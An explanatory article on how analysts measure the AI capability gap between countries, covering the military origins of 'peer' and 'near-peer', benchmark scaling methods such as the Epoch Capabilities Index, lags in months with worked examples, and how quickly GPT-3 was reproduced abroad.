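# Measuring capability gaps between national AI research groups: peers and near-peers

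## What do "peer" and "near-peer" mean, and what is being compared?

Governments, think tanks and AI companies try to estimate how far apart countries are in AI research, especially how far China is behind the United States. They usually compare the strongest AI models that groups in each country have built. They often express the gap as a length of time, meaning that one country's best model can do today roughly what the other's could do some months ago.

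It is unclear whether a group six months behind the leader is a "peer", a "near-peer", or neither. Writers on AI policy use both words freely. They took them from American military planning, where a peer was a country that might hold its own against the United States in a war. The words weren't designed to describe differences in test scores.

### What the groups build

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set those numbers in two main stages. In pre-training, the program predicts each successive token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it still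 follows instructions poorly.

Reinforcement learning comes next, usually after a shorter stage in which the model imitates good example answers. The model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt from a person, a second model that imitates human judgements, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The technique is older than language models, and researchers had used it to train programs that play Go and video games at a very high level.

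Both stages use compute, the computing power that goes into training, testing and running models. As a rule of thumb, pre-training a model of the standard design takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes about 17 days with ten thousand chips and 174 days with one thousand. A shortage of chips can therefore delay a group by months, even if it is behind in nothing else.

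Researchers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems, programming jobs and examination questions. Every model gets the same tasks, so the scores are comparable. A model trained on the questions can score well by recall, so some organisations keep a benchmark's tasks private, which makes it a held-out benchmark. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date.

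Open-weight models and distillation make it harder to separate one group's work from another's. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so a group in another country can run it, study it, and train it further without paying for the pre-training. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can put many questions to a rival's model and train a cheaper model to produce similar answers. The cheaper model may come to match the stronger one on many tasks, even if its developer could never have built the stronger one.

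### Groups and countries

Companies, universities and state laboratories train AI models, so a national comparison has to combine these groups in some way. The simplest way is to compare each country's single best model. This is clear, but it makes the result depend heavily on one organisation. If one country has a single company at the frontier and no other serious developer, and another has five companies that all trail by three months, the first country leads on this measure. The measure doesn't show that the order would flip if that one company lost its chief scientists or ran out of money.

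Assigning groups to countries also takes some care. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so its nationality is open to argument. Most of the available data concern the United States and China, and there is much less on Britain, France, South Korea or any other country.

### Where the words come from

The vocabulary dates from the 1990s, when American planners needed a name for a possible successor to the Soviet Union. In May 1997, US Secretary of Defense William Cohen used the term "global peer competitor" in an official forecast in *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review* (Cohen, 1997). He meant a rival with the military strength to oppose American forces in every region, as the Soviet Union had in the Cold War. He expected none before 2015 but thought one might emerge after that, and he noted that some people saw the potential in Russia and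 China. He assumed that the United States would stay engaged abroad and keep its military superiority.

Cohen released the review on 19 May and was using "near peer" by 22 May, when he spoke about it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In that speech, *Remarks on U.S. Military Strategy* (1997), he repeated the review's forecast that neither a "regional great power" nor a global peer competitor would emerge for ten to fifteen years, but he said "near peer competitor" instead of global peer competitor. He gave no sign of meaning anything different by it, so the two terms were loose synonyms almost from the start.

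The fullest early treatment came from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In *The Emergence of Peer Competitors*, Szayna, Byman and colleagues (2001) called the possible rise of a peer probably the most important long-term planning problem for the Defense Department. They used "hegemon" for the dominant power and "proto-peer" for a state that is not yet a peer but could become one. Their model showed how the two interact as the proto-peer chooses among ways of gathering power and the hegemon chooses among ways of holding it back. A policy that was too confrontational risked making an enemy of a power that might have stayed neutral, and one that was too conciliatory could speed a competitor's growth. They also examined how the hegemon's errors of perception affected the outcome, which is one reason to measure a gap well.

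RAND defines a full peer as a state, or a group of challengers, with both the power and the motivation to confront the United States. The confrontation must be global and sustained, and strong enough that "the ultimate outcome of a conflict is in doubt" even when the United States uses its resources well and in time. This wording deserves some caution because it is quoted secondhand, from a draft article by Jasonkwe, a Wikipedia editor, that collects these definitions. According to Jasonkwe, the Pentagon has no formal definition of "near-peer". The draft equates the term with RAND's "proto-peer", but the match is poor. A proto-peer is a state with the potential to become a peer, however weak it is now, whereas most people who write "near-peer" mean a state that is already close.

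For some years, "near-peer" referred to an imaginary opponent used in budget planning. In a study written ahead of the 2001 defence review, an analyst at the Army War College warned that Congress would have little sympathy for weapons programmes based on a "hypothetical" near-peer while there were few signs of one. By the late 2010s the term was being applied to real countries, but people disagreed about which ones. At a U.S. Senate hearing during the 116th Congress (2019–2020), Moscow and Beijing were described together as "near-peer rivals". Analysts at RAND (2019) rejected that pairing. They classed China as a peer competitor and Russia as neither peer nor near-peer, "but rather a well-armed rogue state". Other RAND researchers, Mazarr, Frederick and Crane (2022), again called both countries near-peer rivals in *Understanding a New Era of Strategic Competition*. RAND researchers had thus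 classified each country in two different ways, with no test that could have settled either case.

The 2023 Washington Examiner opinion piece *It's time to retire the term 'near-peer' competitor* complained that "near-peer" implies a state that may have similar capabilities but can never be an equal. The complaint has some merit, because "near" can describe either a closing gap or a fixed rank, and people who use the term seldom specify which they mean.

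Pentagon officials meanwhile moved towards a different term. Mark Esper, Secretary of Defense in Donald Trump's first term, called China a "pacing threat" in a 2020 speech in Honolulu, according to the Cobb County Courier's *US leaders view China as a ‘pacing threat’* (2025). The same explainer describes a pacing threat as a rising rival, already a near-peer, against which a nation measures its strength and directs its resources. The wording varied under Joe Biden. Colin Kahl, the undersecretary for policy, explained "pacing threat" to his staff as the only country able to pose a systemic challenge to the United States, as Garamone reported in *Official Talks DOD Policy Role in Chinese Pacing Threat, Integrated Deterrence*. John Kirby, speaking for the Department of Defense, insisted that China was a pacing challenge and not a pacing threat. The 2022 National Defense Strategy settled on "the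 overall pacing challenge" for China and "acute threat" for Russia, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *National Defense Strategy says China is the biggest challenge to the US* (2022).

The newest official language almost entirely stops comparing rank. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, as quoted in an Army War College article, describes China as a rising economic and military challenger against which the United States must keep a "favorable balance of military power".

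### "Peer" in writing about AI

The word "peer" was used in AI policy before today's language models existed. In December 2019, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on war between rising and ruling powers, published *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* in the magazine *The National Interest*. Allison (2019) attacked the view, which he saw as common among American national security officials, that China could never be more than a near-peer in AI. He wrote that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor". A later version written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, kept the phrase. The text on the website of the Belfer Center, the Harvard research centre that Allison once directed, says China was such a competitor "in commercial and national security applications of AI".

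In 2020, Allison and Schmidt were worried about China overtaking the United States in *applying* AI over the following decade. A country can be very good at putting face recognition into shops and police stations without training the most capable model in the world, so a comparison of frontier models cannot confirm or refute their claim. *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, December 2021) compared China with the United States in technology more broadly, and acknowledged Schmidt as an outside reviewer.

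Schmidt later told a Harvard forum, in November 2024, that the United States was falling behind China in the race for more powerful AI. A year earlier, at the same forum, he had said the United States was ahead (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). The facts may have changed that fast, but without a stated measure it is hard to know whether he had changed his mind about the same thing or was talking about two different things.

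More recently, Williams (2025), in *The Washington Quarterly*, called China "a peer competitor in AI" without qualification. His essay covers national policy, Xi Jinping's science strategy and the Chinese AI sector. He urges the United States to adopt AI across the whole country, especially in government, because he expects it to become as ubiquitous as electricity. He is describing a contest between economies and states, and does not claim that Chinese and American models score the same.

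### Months are a different quantity

RAND's test for a peer concerns the likely outcome of a war, while a lag in months measures the time between two things that developers have built, and no formula converts one into the other.

A country can trail the leader by years and still count as a peer. The Soviet Union, which was Cohen's own model of a peer and became the standard example, tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about 49 months after the American test in New Mexico. Gaps in AI are now commonly measured by this kind of delay. The Soviet Union also owed some of its progress to the United States, because its physicists worked partly from a design that spies had passed to them.

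It is unclear how far the Soviet example applies to AI. A modest stock of older bombs deters nearly as well as a larger stock of new ones, so the Soviet Union's late start mattered less and less over time. If AI is similar, a six-month lag may hardly matter once the follower's models are good enough for the purposes its government cares about. But some uses of AI may give an advantage to whoever has the newest system. A model that finds software flaws is most useful before the other side has found and repaired them, and a model that speeds up AI research helps its owner build the next one sooner. A six-month lag could matter a great deal for those uses.

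The military terms also imply hostility. RAND's definition of a peer requires the motivation to confront the United States as well as the power to do so, and Jasonkwe notes that people do not call Britain or France peer adversaries because both are allies. A lag, by contrast, can be calculated for any country, including allies such as France and Canada.

For AI, the words need a narrower sense that leaves out war and motive. A peer is a rival that can match the leader across the board and keep doing so by its own means. A near-peer comes close to the leader, or matches it in some respects, but does not match it across the board or does not do so by its own means. What counts as "across the board" depends on evidence about particular tasks and resources. A lag in months helps show whether a rival matches the leader, but it shows little about whether the rival did so by its own means, because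 a follower that distilled the leader's model and one that invented its own methods can get the same score on the same day.

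## How is a capability gap turned into points or months?

Subtracting one model's benchmark score from another's gives a score gap, which holds for one test on one date. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scored about 39% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that some models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%. The gap is about fifty percentage points, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot needs three months or two years to close it.

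A lag in months can be measured backward or forward in time. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. Suppose two cars are on the same road, and the second passes a petrol station that the first passed twenty minutes ago. The backward-looking lag is twenty minutes. The forward-looking lag is also twenty minutes if the second car covers the stretch ahead as fast as the first one did, and longer if it is slower.

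Most published lags look backward. They compare models that already exist, so anyone can check the dates. A forward-looking lag is a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter analysis, points out that such a forecast depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much new AI systems will speed up AI research.

### Percentages, odds and months

No model can score above 100%, so percentages bunch together near the top of a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, so DeepSeek's model got two and a half times as many questions wrong. If the scores had been 52% and 46%, the same six-point gap would have separated two models that both get about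 half the questions wrong.

A test can't separate models that score very close to its maximum or minimum. Both of these models scored 96% on problems from a 2024 student mathematics contest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that the first GPT model and its much stronger successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath. Between these extremes, a percentage reflects the difficulty of the test as much as the ability of the model. In data from the research organisation Epoch AI, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% on FrontierMath.

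Comparing odds of success instead of percentage scores corrects for the 100% ceiling, because odds have no upper limit and a better model can always increase its lead. The odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so 96% is 24 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. GPT-5.5's lead of 96% over 90% on GPQA-Diamond is therefore a factor of 2.7, whereas a lead of 52% over 46%, also six points, would be a factor of 1.3.

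Benchmark scores are hard to interpret, and so are the scales that statisticians build from them. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at about 2.6 on their scale and admit that this number means little alone. They suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", which helps only people who have used both models. A lag in months is easier to understand. Someone who has never heard of GPQA can understand that one country's models can do today what another's could do in February, and can compare that delay with the time it takes to pass a law or build a data centre.

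### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Measuring a lag requires a way to tell when two models from different months are equally capable, but old and new models have often taken different tests. Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, on one scale.

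CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one parameter per question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Ability one unit above difficulty gives 73%, two units gives 88%, and the curve flattens as it nears 100%.

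Rearranging the formula gives the odds, p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). If models A and B attempt the same task, dividing A's odds by B's gives e^(θA − θB), because the difficulty δ cancels. This ratio is therefore the same on an easy task as on a hard one, which makes a single number for the gap meaningful as long as the formula is roughly true of the models.

Statisticians call this the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, gives this independence from the choice of questions as one reason for the model's special status. Another is that the total number of correct answers carries all the information about ability. If two AI models attempt the same tasks and each solves sixty, they get the same ability estimate, even if one solved the easy tasks and the other a mixture of easy and very hard ones. This can hide differences between countries, since a country's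 models may be strong in a few hard fields and weak elsewhere.

The analyst estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from a table of successes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Software searches for the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the table. A task that most models fail gets a high difficulty. A model that wasn't run on every task can still get an ability estimate, provided it shares enough tasks with the others.

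CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It kept the models' token budgets and supporting software the same, and fixed the set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Mathematics therefore gets a fifth of the weight, though all four models in CAISI's published comparison scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests and the results barely separate them.

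### A worked example: GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI converts θ into points, so that a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. This is close to the Elo scale in chess, where a 400-point lead gives expected odds of ten to one. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points either way.

The score gap is 460 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds on any given task (3 to the power of 460/200). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%.

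The same 460 points produce different percentage gaps depending on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, a difference of nine percentage points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 58% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points.

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is 460 points, give or take about 40, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10 to 16 times the other model's. Even at the low end of that range, GPT-5.5 would have a better than 90% chance of solving a task that the other model solves half the time.

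The factor of 12.5 applies to the odds of solving a single task, and a benchmark's average moves much less. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved three tasks 2%, 50% and 98% of the time, it would average 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5 would solve them 20%, 93% and nearly 100% of the time and average 71%, which is only about 2.4 times the odds. Most of the advantage disappears because one task is too hard for both models and another is too easy. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles whose tasks are not public, GPT-5.5 actually scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, a difference of about 4.4 times the odds. Some of the shortfall from 12.5 comes from this averaging, and some may come from combining five domains into one number.

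To turn the gap into months, CAISI asked when the American frontier had been at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. It found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so it put the lag at about eight months. The American frontier had therefore risen by about 460 points in that time, roughly a tripling of the odds every three and a half months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

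The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score and covers many more models than the government's scale. It uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, while the government's scale uses success or failure on each task. This lets Epoch AI include results published by others as well as its own tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks.

The formula has an extra term. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

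score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

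Benchmarks have different slopes partly because some have a wider spread of question difficulty than others. A test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models very well near that level and hardly at all elsewhere, while a test with a wide range of difficulty gives some information about many models but is noisier about each. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to the trade-off between a sensor's sensitivity and its range.

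Because the slope differs between benchmarks, a gap in ECI points doesn't correspond to a fixed ratio of odds. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whereas the government's scale would give the same factor for both. The index treats a steep benchmark as stronger evidence than a shallow one, but a reader can't convert a gap into a success rate without specifying a benchmark.

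The scale is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, showed that the formula fits equally well if someone adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretches both and shrinks the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. It estimates everything else with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average of those values with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so that tests the model got completely right or completely wrong don't decide its position.

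Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures a model's capabilities. Across the 179 models and 38 benchmarks in their study, the formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but with some clear misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. This makes the scale least reliable at the top, where the leader is.

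Scores on this scale track a more concrete measure, the time horizon. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

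Dividing a gap in points by the rate at which the frontier is improving converts it to months. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without that ability had risen by 6 points a year. A gap of five points is therefore worth about four months at the recent rate and ten months at the older one. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on the Moonshot model, accepts that the model is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, but adds that "the months are denser now". If the frontier speeds up while a lag stays at six months, the gap in capability grows.

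### Weights chosen by hand

The alternative to a fitted scale is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one called the Intelligence Index, and its staff decide how much each benchmark counts. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* criticises the index because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it, and because a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard test with the same weight. On this index, the same analysis put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind the nearest American models, less than a third of its lag on the ECI.

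Still, the analyst concedes that the Artificial Analysis rankings match users' experience well, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. A hand-weighted index is also easier to understand, since anyone can look up the weights and object to them. Fitted scales still depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts only tests with scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out rankings such as WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages made by models. Kimi K3's WebDev Arena result was one of its best, but it can't raise the model's ECI.

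Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reject a continuous scale. They argue that every benchmark belongs to the period in which it was designed, so they divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compare models only on benchmarks from their own era. This avoids having to decide how a 2023 test of school mathematics relates to a 2026 test of software projects. But the results depend on where the eras begin and which benchmarks represent each one, and the team chose those partly by "personal taste".

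### A worked example: Kimi K3 in months

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model had no official ECI score yet, so the newsletter analyst used results published by Moonshot and Epoch to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

One way to date that score is to find the American models on either side of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was slightly weaker, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, was stronger. The American frontier must have passed Kimi K3's level between those dates, so Kimi K3 lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months. The analyst chose a central estimate of 5.27 months because Kimi K3's score was much closer to the older model's.

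A second way is to fit a straight line through each country's frontier models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which gave 6.1 months. This figure is larger because Kimi K3's position above China's earlier trend has little effect on the fitted line. The analyst prefers it for describing the long run, but admits that a straight line could hide a real acceleration.

For the forward-looking lag, the analyst used Claude Mythos Preview as the target, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April 2026. The Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the model came out. The 90% band around the trend gives a lag of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

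This figure is measured from the day the leader's model came out. The same projection implies that China would need another 7.7 months from 16 July 2026. Both can reasonably be called a "forward-looking lag", but they differ by more than three months, so a report has to give the starting date.

The target score is also uncertain. Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's strength on its own variant of the index, which uses mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect the two versions to compare them directly, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation. The analyst's converted score of 161 has an interval from 158 to 166. Moonshot's models have improved by about 13.8 points a year, and at that rate each point of error in the target moves the date they are projected to reach it by almost a month.

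### How the edition and the error bars move the answer

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new models or test results arrive, so a model's ECI score can change even without new data of its own. In a spring 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9. By the September data, the order had reversed, with GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 154.6. Gemini's two-point drop equals about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

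Kimi K3's score also changed, to 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The table below uses the September scores for the American models. For each of four Kimi K3 scores, it shows which American models Kimi K3 falls between and the lag on the day of its announcement.

| Kimi K3's score | American frontier models just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
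| 154.7 (bottom of the interval) | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 7.1 to 7.9 |
| 155.5 (the preliminary score) | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 to 7.1 |
| 157.3 (the September score) | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| 159.7 (top of the interval) | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.8 to 4.4 |

The preliminary score gives a longer lag here than it did in July because GPT-5.3 Codex now scores above it. Mixing a score from one edition with a list from another can therefore accidentally add a month or two to the lag. The September score brings the lag back to the original 4.4 to 5.3 months. The table leaves out the uncertainty in the American scores, so it may understate the uncertainty in the lag.

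The rule for calling two models equal can shorten the measured lag. Between January and late May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. But at 14 points a year, an 8-point gain should take about seven months, and Epoch compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measures the lag back to the most recent date on which the leading model was "not significantly better" than the open one. If the scores are uncertain, a closed model that is probably better still counts as tied with the open one, which shortens the lag.

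### What release dates do to a lag

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps, and a backward-looking lag jumps with it. To compare the United States and China, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and counts the time since the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal.

On the September scores, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model on 15 July 2026, at 153.6. The leading American model had last been at that level on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, so the lag was 7.1 months. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. It then grew by a day each day because no stronger Chinese model appeared, reaching 5.9 months by 1 September. A writer could accurately report any of these three figures, depending on the date chosen within those seven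 weeks.

For the same reason, small differences in score can change the lag a lot. In the September data, GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.2 points above Kimi K3, just outside the one-point margin. If GPT-5.4 Pro scored a quarter of a point lower, the rule would treat the two as equal, and the lag on 16 July would drop from 4.4 months to 2.8.

Averaging the lag over many days removes most of this noise, and so does fitting trend lines. Fitting a line to the frontier also requires choosing whose progress it should describe. In the newsletter analysis, China's overall trend reaches Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, but the trends for two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, reach it on 23 and 31 December 2026. The country's best company may be improving faster than the national line suggests, or it may just have had a good year, in which case picking it out afterwards makes the country's progress look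 faster than it is.

The best single model shows what a country can do today. A trend line better shows what it can do repeatedly, which is closer to what "peer" means, but the line is slow to reflect a real change in the country's pace. Both measures date models by public release, although a company may use a model internally for weeks first. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release to partners.

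## How quickly were large language models reproduced in other countries?

Another way to measure the gap between countries is to count the months between one group publishing a landmark model and a group in another country reproducing it. This avoids trend lines and forecasts, but it needs a rule for what counts as a reproduction, and different rules can give dates more than a year apart.

### What counts as a reproduction

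A group reproduces a result when it achieves what another group has already shown, whether or not it uses the same method. The easiest claim to make is that a new model has as many parameters as the original. Training a model that large shows that the group can get a very large number of chips to work together, which is hard. It shows much less about how good the model is, because a huge model trained on too little text can be worse than a small one trained on plenty.

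A stricter definition of reproduction requires similar scores on public benchmarks. Developers usually run these tests themselves, and the questions may be in a model's training data. Similar scores on held-out benchmarks would be better evidence, but few early models have such scores.

The strictest rule is that the second group must develop the ability without using the first group's published methods, staff or model outputs. This is close to the "own means" requirement for being a peer. It is also the hardest rule to check, because researchers everywhere read the leading groups' papers.

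### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.1 × 10²³.

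The table compares GPT-3 with seven later models from outside the United States. Most figures come from the developers' own papers and announcements. Compute figures marked "about" are estimates, mostly made with the same rule of thumb. MMLU is a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10²³ operations) | Hardware | Results compared with GPT-3 |
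|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, United States | May 2020 | 175 | 3.1 | Nvidia V100 | |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | April 2021 | 200 | about 0.6 | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 | Benchmark scores only for versions of up to 13 billion parameters |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 announced, 82 in the main paper | about 0.7 (82-billion version) | 1,024 Nvidia A100 | Tested mainly in Korean |
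| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, China | June 2021 | 1,750, only some active at a time | no firm figure | reportedly a Chinese supercomputer | No full technical paper with the announcement |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 | about 3.2 | Nvidia GPUs | About equal |
| Gopher | DeepMind, Britain | December 2021 | 280 | 6.3 | 4,096 Google TPU v3 | Clearly better (60% on MMLU) |
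| BLOOM | BigScience, international | July 2022 | 176 | about 3.9 | 384 Nvidia A100 | Weaker in English |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | August 2022 | 130 | about 3.1 | 768 Nvidia A100 | Slightly better (44.8% on MMLU) |

PanGu-α, trained on Chinese-designed chips, exceeded GPT-3's parameter count 11 months after GPT-3's release, which was a serious engineering achievement. But the full-size model had only about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and its developers published benchmark scores only for much smaller versions, so they did not show that it matched GPT-3's ability.

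Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the comparison is misleading because Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model. It sent each token through only a few of its many blocks, leaving most of its parameters unused, whereas GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token. A useful comparison would need both models' active parameters, training tokens and test results, and the academy's announcement did not give enough of these.

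HyperCLOVA is hard to compare with GPT-3 because Naver built it for Korean, which made up a tiny share of GPT-3's training text. A model can easily beat GPT-3 in Korean and still be weaker overall, and HyperCLOVA's 82-billion-parameter version was trained with less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

Jurassic-1 Jumbo, released about 15 months after GPT-3, was the first publicly available model in the table to match it in both size and English scores. DeepMind already had a better model, Gopher, by then. DeepMind's paper dates Gopher to December 2020, which means a British laboratory was able to respond to GPT-3 within seven months. DeepMind did not disclose the model for another year, so the delay was 18 months when measured by public releases.

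An open collaboration of researchers from many countries trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM matched GPT-3 in size and used slightly more compute, but it did worse on English tests, probably partly because its developers spread the training text over 46 human languages as well as programming languages. GLM-130B had a quarter fewer parameters than GPT-3 but did about as well or slightly better in English.

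China's delay in matching GPT-3 was 11 months measured by model size and 26 months by scores on public English benchmarks. A Chinese-language test might give a delay between the two. The published comparisons with GPT-3 used public benchmarks, so they don't establish when a Chinese model matched it on held-out ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle these cases, because its Chinese models begin in 2023 and its scores for older models are very uncertain. Gopher scores 104.0 (90% interval 82 to 110), and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, scores 104.6 (80 to 112). Each interval is about as wide as the frontier's recent gain over two years.

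### Why a close copy took two years

In 2022, Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to explain these delays in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He spent about 500 hours on the project, using public sources and interviewing or emailing about 30 experts.

Cottier defines a replication more narrowly than a reproduction is defined here. The second group must train a model from scratch with an identical architecture (the layout of its layers and connections) and score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Only one deliberate attempt met this standard, OPT-175B, which the American company Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just qualified, and Cottier admits that the threshold is somewhat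 arbitrary. The only other deliberate attempt he knew of, by the independent research collective EleutherAI, had not succeeded.

A long delay can reflect a company's priorities rather than a gap between countries. Meta was in the same country as OpenAI and had far more money, but it released OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, nine months after AI21 Labs in Israel released a model of similar strength.

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the biggest obstacle, followed by finding people who could train models at this scale. He estimated that the average project to build such a model spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, much less than the compute.

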